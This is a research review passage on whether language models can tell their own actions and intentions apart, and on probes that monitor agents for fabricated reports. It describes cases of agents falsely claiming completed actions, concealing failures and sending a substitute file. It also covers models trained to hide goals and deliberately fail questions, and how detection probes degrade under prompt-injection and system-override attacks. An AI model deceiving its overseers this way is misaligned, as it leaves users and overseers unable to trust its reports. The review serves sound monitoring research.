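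A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" is an unlikely answer, or by comparing "bread" with what it had computed before the answer, including its prediction of the next word. To test whether those earlier computations matter, Lindsey used a form of steering that he calls concept injection. He recorded the hidden state just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words. He then added the resulting vector to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 was then more likely to claim the word as its own choice. In one case it said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting.

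Lindsey tested 50 random sentence-word pairs at five injection strengths and a range of layers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer disowned the word. Lindsey compared injecting the matching vector with injecting nothing and with injecting the vector of a random other word. He also injected the matching vector later, at the tokens of the question about the accident. This had no similar effect, so the model wasn't accepting "bread" merely because the injection had put bread in its activations when it answered.

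The injection worked best slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1's layers. In Lindsey's other experiments, which asked models to report injected concepts, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through. Injecting at that layer had no effect on whether the model accepted the forced word as its own. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms for such tasks rather than one general ability to monitor themselves.

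Lindsey gives the rates at which models disowned the forced word only in charts. The often-quoted figure of about 20% comes from a different test in the study, and is how often Opus 4.1 detected and named an injected concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. The smaller drops could be due to chance, because Lindsey took each model's largest drop over all layers and strengths. If a model's true rate of disowning the word were 90% at every setting, the lowest result from 50 independent settings with 50 trials each would still be about 80%. Chance is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.1, where the effect appeared across a range of layers.

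### What the injection establishes

The visible text is the same with and without the injection, and only the model's internal history differs. The change in the model's answer must therefore come from its hidden states, which makes the experiment a causal test. The experiment also meets Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong, because the injected model claims a word that the experimenter wrote.

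It is less clear that the model consults a memory of its intention. The vector represents the topic of bread, not a plan to say "bread", so it might make the sentence seem to be about bread and the forced word look like a natural association. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, but this doesn't rule out that explanation because, as he notes, copying may use early layers while questions about "thoughts" use later ones. On either explanation, the model's verdict depends on earlier internal states.

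Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that attention may compare the model's stored prediction of the next word with the word that actually appeared and flag a mismatch. G. and Lindsey (2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They asked the model to "think of a food" and explain its interest, and prefilled the start of an answer about haggis. After answering, the model had to report whether someone had prefilled its answer.

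G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored attention data (the keys and values that later tokens read) for the user's request with data from a request to describe haggis. This swap could change the verdict even after the model had finished its answer. In five topic areas, the model had given "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. The swap reduced this to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the reverse swap made the model classify answers it had written freely as prefilled, at one or more points of intervention.

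So the model seems to make the comparison when someone asks, as in the look-up mechanism in the stories about Bob and Carla. G. and Lindsey say the model compares the answer with a stored intention. But their swap replaces the whole request, so the model might instead be checking whether the answer fits the request.

They also found a second signal, in the model's uncertainty about its next token. They measured it as entropy,

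*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ,

where *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading those of the other four. The gap was absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with around 70 billion. Part of the explanation is that the models track how surprising each incoming token is, and steering towards higher surprise raised the entropy. Yet when G. and Lindsey applied only the part of their swap that lay along the surprise and entropy directions, the verdict about prefilling did not change. The rest of the swap reproduced the full effect. A probe could therefore find a real signal of authorship that plays no part in what the model says about authorship.

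### What no model can recognise

Outside such experiments, the same text produces the same hidden states, whether Claude or an experimenter wrote "bread". The model can therefore judge only how likely it was to write the text, not whether it did.

Let *p* be the probability that the model would write a particular tool call at this point, and *q* the probability that an experimenter would insert that call. If each of them supplies half the calls, the best possible estimate that the model wrote this one is

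P(model wrote it) = *p* / (*p* + *q*).

Suppose that after an edit the model would run `pytest` 80% of the time, and the experimenter would insert the same call 60% of the time. The best estimate of the probability that the model made the call itself is then 57%, hardly better than a coin toss. Suppose instead that the call looks up the weather in the middle of a bug fix, which the model would do 0.1% of the time and the experimenter would insert 50% of the time. The estimate is then 0.2%. A model can recognise a call as inserted only if the call is out of character, which is why Lindsey's test needs a word as odd as "bread".

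### The case against self-monitoring

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment and argues that models may pass tests of introspection by picking up cues in the text.

In the first, which they call biofeedback, researchers compute labels from a model's own hidden states and show the model example sentences with their labels. The model must then label new sentences. Earlier work took success as a sign that models monitor their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on two Llama models with short descriptions of everyday behaviour, such as telling a crying baby she is loved. Some labels came from the main directions of variation in the hidden states. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings, before any processing by the model, predicted these labels about as well as the model did. Other labels came from a probe trained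 to recognise unethical behaviour. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the data behind this probe so that its direction no longer had an ethical meaning, the model's accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.

They found the same problem in a related study of whether models can report which of two conflicting beliefs is stronger inside them. On one measure, Gemma 3 27B chose the correct label out of three 48% of the time, while a classifier given only the names involved was correct 57% of the time.

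These controls show that the earlier successes didn't require introspection, but not that models lack it. A model might have access to some of its states but not to an arbitrary direction that it never needed for any task.

The second kind of experiment is Lindsey's test of whether a model detects an injected concept. Singh and colleagues added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose only "injected" or "not injected", it often answered "injected" on these trials too. When it could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B couldn't tell the two interventions apart either. The models may therefore detect that something is odd but not its source. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

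Neither re-examination covers the forced-word result, and their objections apply poorly to it. A classifier that sees only the input can't explain it, because the input is identical in the conditions Lindsey compares. A general sense that something is odd doesn't explain it well either, since the injection made the model *less* likely to report a problem, and Lindsey used the vector of an unrelated word as a control.

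A broader objection from Singh and colleagues does apply: behaviour alone can't establish introspection. They reserve the term for a second process that takes the model's own computation as its object, whereas comparing a word with an earlier prediction may be ordinary processing of the context. Lindsey concedes that he did not directly demonstrate a higher-level representation of this kind, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later paper he co-wrote, notes that his study left the mechanisms open. Singh and colleagues, who thank Lindsey for feedback, describe the later paper as a first step towards the evidence they want. They say it found a circuit for detecting anomalies in Gemma 3 27B but did not settle whether this counts as introspection.

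The weaker finding would be enough for a model's reports about its actions. To show that the statement "I ran the tests" depends on an internal record of the run, a developer would only need to show that the record exists and affects the statement, whether or not the process counts as introspection.

### Asking models about turns full of tool calls

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written the earlier turns in a conversation, including turns with many tool calls. They studied the models' behaviour but not their hidden states.

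Their cleanest test asked about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, then inserted text arguing for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and never disowned unaltered text. Stronger prompting raised detection to 95% for inserted reasoning. However, the model often returned to its usual preference without saying that the text was foreign, and sometimes said so but followed the text anyway. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models were much more likely to notice it but about as likely to follow it. Whether a model denies writing a text is therefore a different measurement from whether the text changes its behaviour.

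The results on tool use come from coding sessions based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own sessions from those of other models better than any other model tested, though it was near chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a session as their own if it had solved the problem, and Opus 4.6 said that nearly all the sessions were not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. In some of the data, the testing software had also left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed the results.

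The answer "yes, I made that call" may therefore indicate little more than that the call worked. To test whether a model recognises its own calls, experimenters have to give inserted and genuine calls the same outcome and formatting.

### "Did you make this call?"

The forced-word design can be applied to tool calls fairly directly. While an agent is fixing a bug, the experimenter writes a `send_email` call into its turn, lets the session continue and asks, "Did you make this call?" The question is ambiguous because it could be about whether the model meant to write the call or whether the call ran, and the two can have different answers.

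| Who wrote the call | What the harness did | "Did you mean to write this?" | "Did it run?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ran it | Yes | Yes |
| The model | Dropped it | Yes | No |
| The experimenter | Ran it | No | Yes |
| The experimenter | Did not run it | No | No |

Gurram's swap of Manchester for London falls between these rows because the model meant to write its call, but the harness did not run it as written.

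To test whether the model uses its earlier states, the experimenter can take a vector from sessions in which the model was about to call a tool and inject it before the inserted call. The three accounts concern whether an action happened, but each has a counterpart about whether the model intended the action.

| Account, applied to authorship | Vector from other `send_email` sessions | Vector from sessions with other tools |
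|---|---|---|
| No distinction | The model claims the call no more often than after an unrelated vector | The same |
| Tool-specific | The model claims the call more often | No change |
| Shared | The model claims the call more often | The model claims the call more often |

A result that matches the tool-specific row would not by itself show that the model has a separate signal for each tool. If the model compares a stored plan with the transcript, only a plan to send an email will match an email call, but the comparison could still work the same way for every tool and produce one common signal for "mine" or "not mine". In the forced-word experiment, too, the injected concept had to match the word, but this is little evidence about whether the verdict takes a common form. To test that, the experimenter would have to change the model's state at the point where it gives its verdict, rather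 than the plan it compares with the transcript.

Testing whether the model represents that the email was sent requires a separate intervention, because the plan existed before the harness acted. The vector should come from the difference between sessions in which the harness ran an email call and sessions in which it blocked the same call. The experimenter would add it at a tool result that doesn't show whether the call ran, such as "request received". If the model represents execution separately from authorship, this vector should change its answer to "Did it run?" but not its answer to "Did you mean to write this?" A plan injected before the call should change only the second answer.

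If the injected plan changes both answers, the model is using its intention to act as evidence that it acted, which could explain some fabricated reports about dropped calls. A monitor that relied on the authorship signal would approve those reports, because the model did intend to make the calls.

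## Probes that detect false reports by agents

A developer can train a probe to detect fabricated actions by collecting sessions and labeling those that end in a false report, without first knowing what the model represents about its tool calls. Several groups did this in 2026, and their probes scored well. It is less clear what the probes detect, because sessions with false reports usually differ from those with true reports in more than whether the action took place.

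### Forecasting an unfaithful report

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define an unfaithful report by comparing two yes-or-no judgements. The first, φ_exec, is 1 if the session shows that the agent completed the task as the user required. The second, φ_report, is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

φ_exec < φ_report,

which means that the agent didn't complete the task but the report suggests otherwise. The definition makes no reference to intent. An agent that fails and admits it is faithful, and so is an agent that uses a substitute source and discloses it.

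The second judgement is close to *C*, whether the report claims the action. The first is further from *A*, because it covers the whole task rather than one action. Suppose the user wants an answer from a text file that turns out to be about something else. An agent that opens the file and then answers from general knowledge can truthfully say "I read the file", yet φ_exec is 0. In 365 of the 940 unfaithful sessions, the agent had a task like this, with a file it could open but that didn't contain the answer. A perfect signal for whether "I read the file" is true would not flag any of these sessions in which the agent had opened the file.

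The dataset has nine types of task. Five are impossible: the tool for reading files is broken, the file is irrelevant, an irrelevant file sits beside a decoy that looks useful, the download can't succeed, or the document doesn't exist. The other four are solvable tasks that GPT-5.5 wrote to resemble the impossible ones, with working tools and suitable sources. Three open-weight models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B) attempted the tasks under three sets of instructions: not to give up, to report failures honestly, or no guidance on the matter.

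After discarding incomplete sessions, Xu and colleagues had 3,210 left. Of these, 1,431 were successes, 839 were honest failures and 940 were unfaithful reports. The type of task determined φ_exec, and annotators read only the final report to decide φ_report, so they didn't need to inspect each session in full.

At every step of a session, the researchers recorded the hidden state of the last input token, before the model wrote anything in that step. For a session of *T* steps, they joined three vectors end to end:

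**z** = [**h**₁ ; **m** ; **h**_T].

Here **h**₁ comes from after the agent has read the task but before it acts, and **h**_T from just before it writes the final step with its report. The middle part, **m**, is an average over the last two or three steps before that, with more weight on the later ones. A linear probe on **z** estimates the risk that the report will be unfaithful. All sessions for the same task went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't score well by memorizing individual tasks.

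On new tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the agent. At the standard threshold, it caught 83% to 88% of the unfaithful sessions, and 73% to 78% of the sessions it flagged were unfaithful. Xu and colleagues also had two other language models judge the sessions. The better judge reached an AUROC of at most 0.84, even with the full transcript, including the final report that the probe never saw.

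### How far recognising the task would get

Every unfaithful session in the dataset comes from an impossible task, while most faithful ones come from solvable tasks. Imagine a detector that can tell impossible tasks from solvable ones and nothing else. It gives a high score to all 940 unfaithful sessions and also to the 839 honest failures. A random unfaithful session therefore outscores a random faithful one if the latter was a success, and ties with it if it was an honest failure. Ties count as half, so

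AUROC = (1,431 + ½ · 839) / 2,270 ≈ 0.82.

A detector that could also distinguish the five impossible types would do better, because some of them led to far more unfaithful reports. In the dataset, 72% of sessions with an impossible download ended in an unfaithful report, compared with 34% of sessions with a decoy file. The first two rows of the table show what these two detectors would score, calculated from the counts for each agent.

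| What scores the sessions | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising impossible tasks (calculated) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Recognising the type of task (calculated) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Better judge, full transcript | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Full probe | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Probe without the first step | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Probe without the recent steps | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
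| Probe without the final step | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The judge did about as well as a rule that ignores everything the agent did. It may have struggled mainly to notice that a task was impossible. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini, the other judge, that the tasks were impossible and how to label the reports, it agreed with the human annotators on 96.6% of 584 reports by Qwen3-14B. Without that information, and with only the final answer to judge from, it had an AUROC of 0.80 for the same agent. The two tests used different instructions and different mixes of sessions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the missing information mattered. The probe could learn what an impossible task looks like from hundreds of labelled sessions, while the judges had no labelled examples.

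Recognising the type of task can't fully explain the probe's score, though. Even if the probe separated unfaithful reports from successes perfectly, it would still need an AUROC of roughly 0.75 to 0.83 within the impossible tasks to reach its overall score. Knowing the type of task would give only 0.65 to 0.72 on those tasks. The agent's instructions probably don't explain the rest. A probe trained on two sets of instructions and tested on the third still had an AUROC of about 0.90 or higher, although every test session had the same instructions.

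φ_exec is 0 in all the impossible tasks, so what the probe detects within them can't be whether the agent completed the task. It is more likely a forecast of what the agent will claim. In one example, a PDF contained only a short string of random characters, and Qwen3-14B wrote a general overview with a note that it wasn't based on the document. The probe had put the risk of an unfaithful report at 0.0003. The probe could also be badly wrong. Its estimate had been almost as low when the same model answered "Philosopher's Stone" to a question about a presentation full of random text, without mentioning that the slides were useless.

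### A high score before the first action

Removing the first step lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05, while removing the recent steps made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first step matters because it contains the requirement against which completion should be judged. A linear probe can't make that comparison, however. Its score is a sum,

**w**₁·**h**₁ + **w**₂·**m** + **w**₃·**h**_T + *b*,

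and the first term depends only on the task and the instructions. It can raise or lower the risk for a kind of task, but it adds the same amount whether the agent then succeeds or fails. If anything compares the requirement with the outcome, it is the model itself, and the result would have to be in the later terms. The first step's contribution therefore fits task recognition better than a record of what happened.

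The probe can also run during a session, using the current step in place of the final one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-8B to download the proceedings of a physics conference in 2033. The risk score was already 0.99999 at the first step, before the agent had written its first search, so there was no action yet for the model to represent. The researchers chose this single example, and at the first step the probe has to use **h**₁ twice and leave **m** empty, which may distort the score. But Qwen3-8B's unfaithful sessions also had high average scores from early on, while the scores for the other two agents rose gradually.

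In the same session, the high score triggered a message telling the agent to check whether it had really obtained the evidence, and the risk then fell to 0.27. This drop would be expected if the probe forecasts false claims, since the message makes an honest report more likely. If the probe instead tracked whether the agent had downloaded the proceedings, the score should have stayed the same, because they were no more available than before. However, the message also changed the text on which the probe's score was based, so this isn't a clean test.

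These messages sharply reduced the number of unfaithful reports. That result is weak evidence about the probe, because the message itself contains detailed instructions to be honest. The researchers compared the method with different standing instructions for the agent, so it is unclear whether sending the same message at random moments would have worked as well.

### Two types of task absent from training

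An appendix to the study reports how well the probe works on a type of task missing from its training data. For Qwen3-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on reading PDFs but only 0.50 on web retrieval. PDF tasks resemble the text-file and slide tasks that remained in training, whereas web retrieval involves different tools and evidence.

Adding four labelled web sessions for each combination of instructions and outcome, at most 36 in total, raised the AUROC to 0.84. Doubling the number of examples raised it to 0.86. The hidden states for web tasks therefore contained usable information, but the original probe hadn't learned to use it. A few dozen examples would also be enough for a probe to learn what the impossible web tasks have in common, so the improvement is weak evidence that the probe detects something about the report itself.

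The probe's failure on web retrieval is evidence that it doesn't detect a general mismatch between what an agent did and what the agent will say. As with the truth probes of Ying and colleagues, the failure doesn't rule out a general signal of this mismatch.

### Reading one model's session through another

The probes in *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) target something closer to fabricated actions. Agents used simulated email, shopping and payment services under pressures such as a notice from a supposed superior, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. A language model then compared the agents' reports with a time-ordered record of each session and labelled three kinds of misleading report. Falsification is an explicit claim about a fact, action or result that the record contradicts. Concealment omits an important fact the agent already knew, and equivocation describes a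 known problem evasively.

One agent that had to clean up a mailbox used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and falsely reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. This is a fabricated action in the strict sense. Another case is less clear because the agent did send an email, but not the one it described. It couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file under the original file name, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

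The researchers replayed the sessions through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its hidden states. They tested the probes on sessions by Gemini. Each probe scores every token of the agent's text, and the highest token score becomes the session's score. These probes therefore have access to the report itself, unlike the probe in *MCAIR*.

The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 sessions with a falsified report and 295 without one. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 21 of the 37 (56.8%). At 1% it caught seven, and at 5% it caught all of them. A small change in the threshold could therefore greatly change how many falsified reports a deployed monitor catches.

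The 2% false-alarm setting applies to individual turns, and sessions in the benchmark average 16 turns, so an honest session has many chances to trigger a false alarm. The probe's high AUROC limits how many honest sessions can do so. At this setting, 43.2% of falsified sessions scored below the threshold, and every honest session above it outscored all of them. If more than about 5% of honest sessions had scored above the threshold, the AUROC would have been below the reported 0.979.

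Zhang and colleagues also combined the probes for all three kinds of misleading report. The AUROC fell to 0.943, and at the 2% setting the combined probes caught 35.9% of the misleading sessions. The combined test added only two positive sessions, so it provides almost no evidence about how well probes detect concealment or equivocation.

Gemini wrote the calls and the reports, and GLM-4.7-Flash only processed the text afterwards. The probe's success therefore can't depend on anything that happened inside a model while it was acting. It requires only what a careful reader could work out from the text, that Gemini reported deleting the threads but the record contains no deletion. It also doesn't show whether Gemini's own hidden states distinguished true reports from false ones when it wrote them.

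However, replaying a session doesn't by itself rule out a signal for "I did this". GLM's hidden states are the same as if it had written the session itself, so it may represent everything in the agent's turns as its own actions. A researcher could test this by giving GLM the same sessions in a user message, presented as another agent's log. If the probe did equally well there, it would be detecting a contradiction in the text, regardless of who acted. It could still be a useful monitor, since a developer could use an open-weight model to check any agent's sessions.

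### Asking the model and reading the text

A probe is worth using only if simpler methods do worse. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with two ways of asking the model, using lies about something other than actions. The researchers studied eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For example, one version invents references when answering questions about AI safety and denies having done so. After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and took three readings.

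The first reading came from a probe, and the second came from an activation oracle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an activation oracle as a copy of the model with extra training to answer questions about activations. The researcher feeds a recorded activation into the copy and asks about it in words. The third reading was the model's own response to the question, measured as the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes".

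| Measure | Probe | Activation oracle | Model's own response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC over eight models | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Median share of lies caught at 2% false alarms | 40% | 43% | 39% |
| AUROC, model that invents references | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, model that secretly assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| AUROC, model that deliberately fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

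The probe found little information that wasn't also in the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers. The model could answer "Yes, I was truthful" every time and these probabilities could still give a high AUROC, provided that "No" became slightly more likely after a lie. A developer with access to them could then detect lies fairly well, even though a user who saw only the answer would learn nothing.

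The result is more useful than another high probe score for determining what models represent. If the probability of "No" rises after a lie, the difference between truth and lie affects the model's output, at least when someone asks. This partly meets Harding's requirement that the model use the information. But the hidden goals come from training, whereas the evidence that a model ran the tests is in its context, so a model might be good at one kind of self-report and poor at the other.

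The oracle's small lead may also depend on the set-up. In one task in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it received the activations of the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it was given the full text.

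The other obvious baseline is a classifier that uses only the text. In *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), predictions from hidden states recorded before the report did not beat a trained text classifier when results were pooled over conditions. *MCAIR* has no such classifier and compares its probe with judges that had no labelled examples, so part of the probe's lead may come from its training rather than its access to hidden states. A text classifier trained on the same sessions would show how large that part is. In the login experiment, word counts alone achieved much of what the probe did.

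### Separating the action from the claim and the motive

A label for false reports combines at least two facts. If we treat φ_exec as *A* and φ_report as *C*, the sessions in *MCAIR* fall into three groups.

| | Report claims completion (*C* = 1) | Report admits failure (*C* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed (*A* = 1) | 1,431 faithful | None |
| Task not completed (*A* = 0) | 940 unfaithful | 839 faithful |

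Suppose the hidden states contain one signal for *C* and another for *A*. A linear probe could then separate unfaithful sessions from the others perfectly using the score *C* − *A*, which is 1 for unfaithful sessions and 0 for all the others. Let *t* be 1 if the task is impossible and 0 if it is solvable. The score *C* + *t* separates the sessions equally well, because it is 2 for unfaithful sessions and 1 for all the others. In this dataset *t* always equals 1 − *A*, so the two scores differ only by a constant, and further analysis of the same labels could not distinguish a probe that reads *A* from one that recognises impossible tasks.

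Motive is a third factor. If two agents fail in the same way, but one admits it and the other claims success, they may have differed before either wrote its report. The second might give more weight to an instruction not to give up, or be more inclined to please the user. A probe could predict the false claim by detecting that motive. In *AgentDecept*, where the researchers deliberately put agents under pressure, the probe might partly detect the pressure.

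To isolate *A*, a researcher has to vary it within the same task. For example, the user asks for a summary of a text file in every session, but the tool for reading files is broken in a random half of them. The task, the instructions and **h**₁ are then the same in both halves, so the first step can no longer help the probe.

The claim must also be the same in both halves, so the researcher can write "I read the file" into the agent's turn in each and read the hidden state at the sentence's last token. Keeping only the sessions in which the agent says this on its own would reintroduce differences in motive, because agents that say it after a failed call are a selected group. The inserted sentence may be more unexpected for the model when the tool is broken, and a probe could detect that, so the result should also hold for claims that agents made unprompted.

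Even then, only the half with a working tool contains the text of the file. In the sessions with a broken tool, the user could paste the same text into the conversation before the agent reports. The model would then have the same information about the file in both halves, but would have obtained it with its own call only in the first.

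## Whether probes carry over to other tools, errors and channels

The tool-specific and shared accounts differ mainly in whether a probe trained on one tool should work on another. The results in earlier sections are mixed, since the tool-call vector of Gong and colleagues worked in domains other than those it was derived from, but the *MCAIR* probe did no better than chance on web retrieval. Other researchers have tested whether probes carry over to new kinds of error, to sessions under attack, to text that arrives by a different route, and to a different tool with the same effect.

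### From one kind of error to another

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong tool calls in open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each of 18 models answered 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model writes the right call. An automatic checker marked each response as correct or as one of six kinds of error, such as a missing parameter or a value of the wrong type. The researchers dropped the models with the highest error rates, which left 14. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each call in every fifth layer and trained a separate linear probe for each layer recorded.

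When the training data included all six kinds of error, the probes for most models had an AUROC above 0.80 in most layers. The scores peaked in the middle to late layers and averaged about 0.06 higher in the 70-billion-parameter models than in those with around 8 billion. An earlier study, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), used only the last layer, and its probes classified 72.7% to 86.4% of calls correctly, depending on the model. It left robustness across new tools to future work.

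Yeats and colleagues divided the errors into two groups to test whether probes transfer between them. One group contained wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors. The other contained unnecessary calls, invented tool or parameter names, and values of the wrong type. Probes trained on either group and tested on the other had an AUROC above 0.75 in many of the models. Probes on the largest models scored about 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those on the smaller ones, with a slight advantage in the middle layers. A second way of dividing the errors gave similar results. Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes detect whether a call is correct in general, rather than particular kinds of mistake.

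Their published error rates suggest a simpler explanation for part of this. Of the 750 requests, 600 involve Python tools, 100 Java and 50 JavaScript, and the models did far worse on Java and JavaScript. The last column shows how well a detector would do on the four largest models if it recognised only the programming language and gave the highest score to the language with the most errors.

| Model | Errors, Python | Errors, Java | Errors, JavaScript | AUROC from the language alone (calculated) |
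|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.2% | 42% | 24% | 0.78 |
| watt-tool-70B | 3.0% | 35% | 26% | 0.79 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 5.5% | 36% | 24% | 0.73 |
| CoALM-70B | 9.5% | 36% | 42% | 0.68 |

If both groups of errors are more common in Java and JavaScript, a probe could learn to detect the language from one group and get a transfer score of around 0.75 on the other without any general signal for correctness. Yeats and colleagues don't break the error types down by language, so it is unclear how much of the transfer this explains. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same calculation gives 0.69 to 0.78 for the nine models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't predict that larger models should do better. Repeating the transfer test on only the Python requests would remove the problem, though few errors would remain.

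In the four largest models, the group with unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong types contained only 25 to 32 errors per model. At least 70% of these were wrong types, so tests of transfer to "new error types" mostly measure transfer to that one kind of error.

The probes would also raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of the wrong calls, probes on the later layers of the largest models also flagged about 34% of the correct calls, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50% to 60%. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, a probe on one of the largest models would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 300 correct ones.

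Even a perfect version of this probe would not detect fabricated actions, because it classifies calls by whether they are correct. If an agent writes a flawless `pytest` call and the harness drops it, the probe should still classify the call as correct. If the agent runs the wrong test file, the probe should classify the call as an error, although the agent can truthfully say that it ran some tests. At the last token of the call, nothing has run yet, so *A* is 0 for every call in the dataset. The study offers an analogy for the shared account. If a model has a general signal for "this call is wrong", it could also have one for "this was done", but the two signals would serve different purposes.

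### From ordinary sessions to attacks

A probe for wrong calls can also fail when the same errors occur under different circumstances. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary sessions from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They then tested the probes on other tasks, both in ordinary sessions and under three kinds of attack. The probe used the last layer's hidden state from just before the model wrote its call. For comparison, they measured the model's entropy, or uncertainty, averaged over the tokens of the call. The table gives the probe's AUROC, with entropy's in brackets.

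| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 (0.72) | 0.62 (0.80) | 0.70 (0.74) |
| Prompt injection | 0.68 (0.72) | 0.64 (0.82) | 0.70 (0.76) |
| Tool poisoning | 0.71 (0.73) | 0.64 (0.80) | 0.73 (0.76) |
| System override | 0.62 (0.71) | 0.58 (0.78) | 0.43 (0.76) |

The probes remained effective under two of the attacks but did worse in all three models under system override. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe scored 0.43, which means it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. This was the only condition in which the probe differed statistically significantly from the simpler measures after correcting for multiple comparisons.

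The comparison favours entropy, because the researchers computed it from the call itself, while the probe had to predict before the call existed. But this can't explain why the probe got so much worse under one attack, since it had the same disadvantage in every condition. The probes were weak to begin with, perhaps because the researchers had only 1,027 training records for three models and usually trained a separate probe for each step of a session. Bhandari and Lingthep don't identify the cause of the reversal. A developer who had tested the Qwen2.5-14B probe only in ordinary sessions and under the other two attacks would have had no warning of the reversal.

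### From the chat to the tool channel

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed identical malicious instructions, such as one to change the recipient of an email, in either the user's message or a tool's description. For each of 50 cases, they also wrote a harmless version of the same length for each channel. They trained probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts in one channel and tested them in the other.

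Matching the prompts' lengths was essential. When the researchers made the harmless version by deleting the malicious instruction, the probes were 100% accurate because they only had to detect which prompt was longer.

The table gives results for four of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. The probe figures are accuracies, so 0.50 is chance. The last column comes from activation patching, in which the researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the malicious prompt into the harmless prompt. A positive value means the model's next-token probabilities moved towards those for the malicious prompt.

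| Layer | Chat to chat | Tool to tool | Chat to tool | Tool to chat | Shift after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.75 | −0.090 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.026 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.60 | +0.095 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.095 |

The probes worked well on the channel they were trained on but mostly failed on others. In GPT-OSS 120B, their accuracy on other channels averaged 0.50 to 0.51 over the middle two thirds of the layers. Syed and Yasaei conclude that the direction separating malicious from harmless prompts is largely specific to the channel.

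However, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a direction carries over. A probe classifies a prompt by whether **w**·**h** + *b* is above or below zero. If moving a prompt from the chat to the tool channel adds the same vector **c** to every hidden state, every score changes by **w**·**c** and the order of the prompts stays the same. The AUROC would not change, but a large enough shift would put all the prompts on the same side of zero. The probe would then label them all malicious or all harmless, and get exactly half of them right. The accuracy of 0.50 from chat to tool at layers 32 and 64 fits this explanation as well as it fits a useless direction. The accuracy of 0.80 from tool to chat at layer 32 also suggests that the channels share something there. Reporting AUROC, or resetting *b* with a few examples from the new channel, would distinguish the two explanations.

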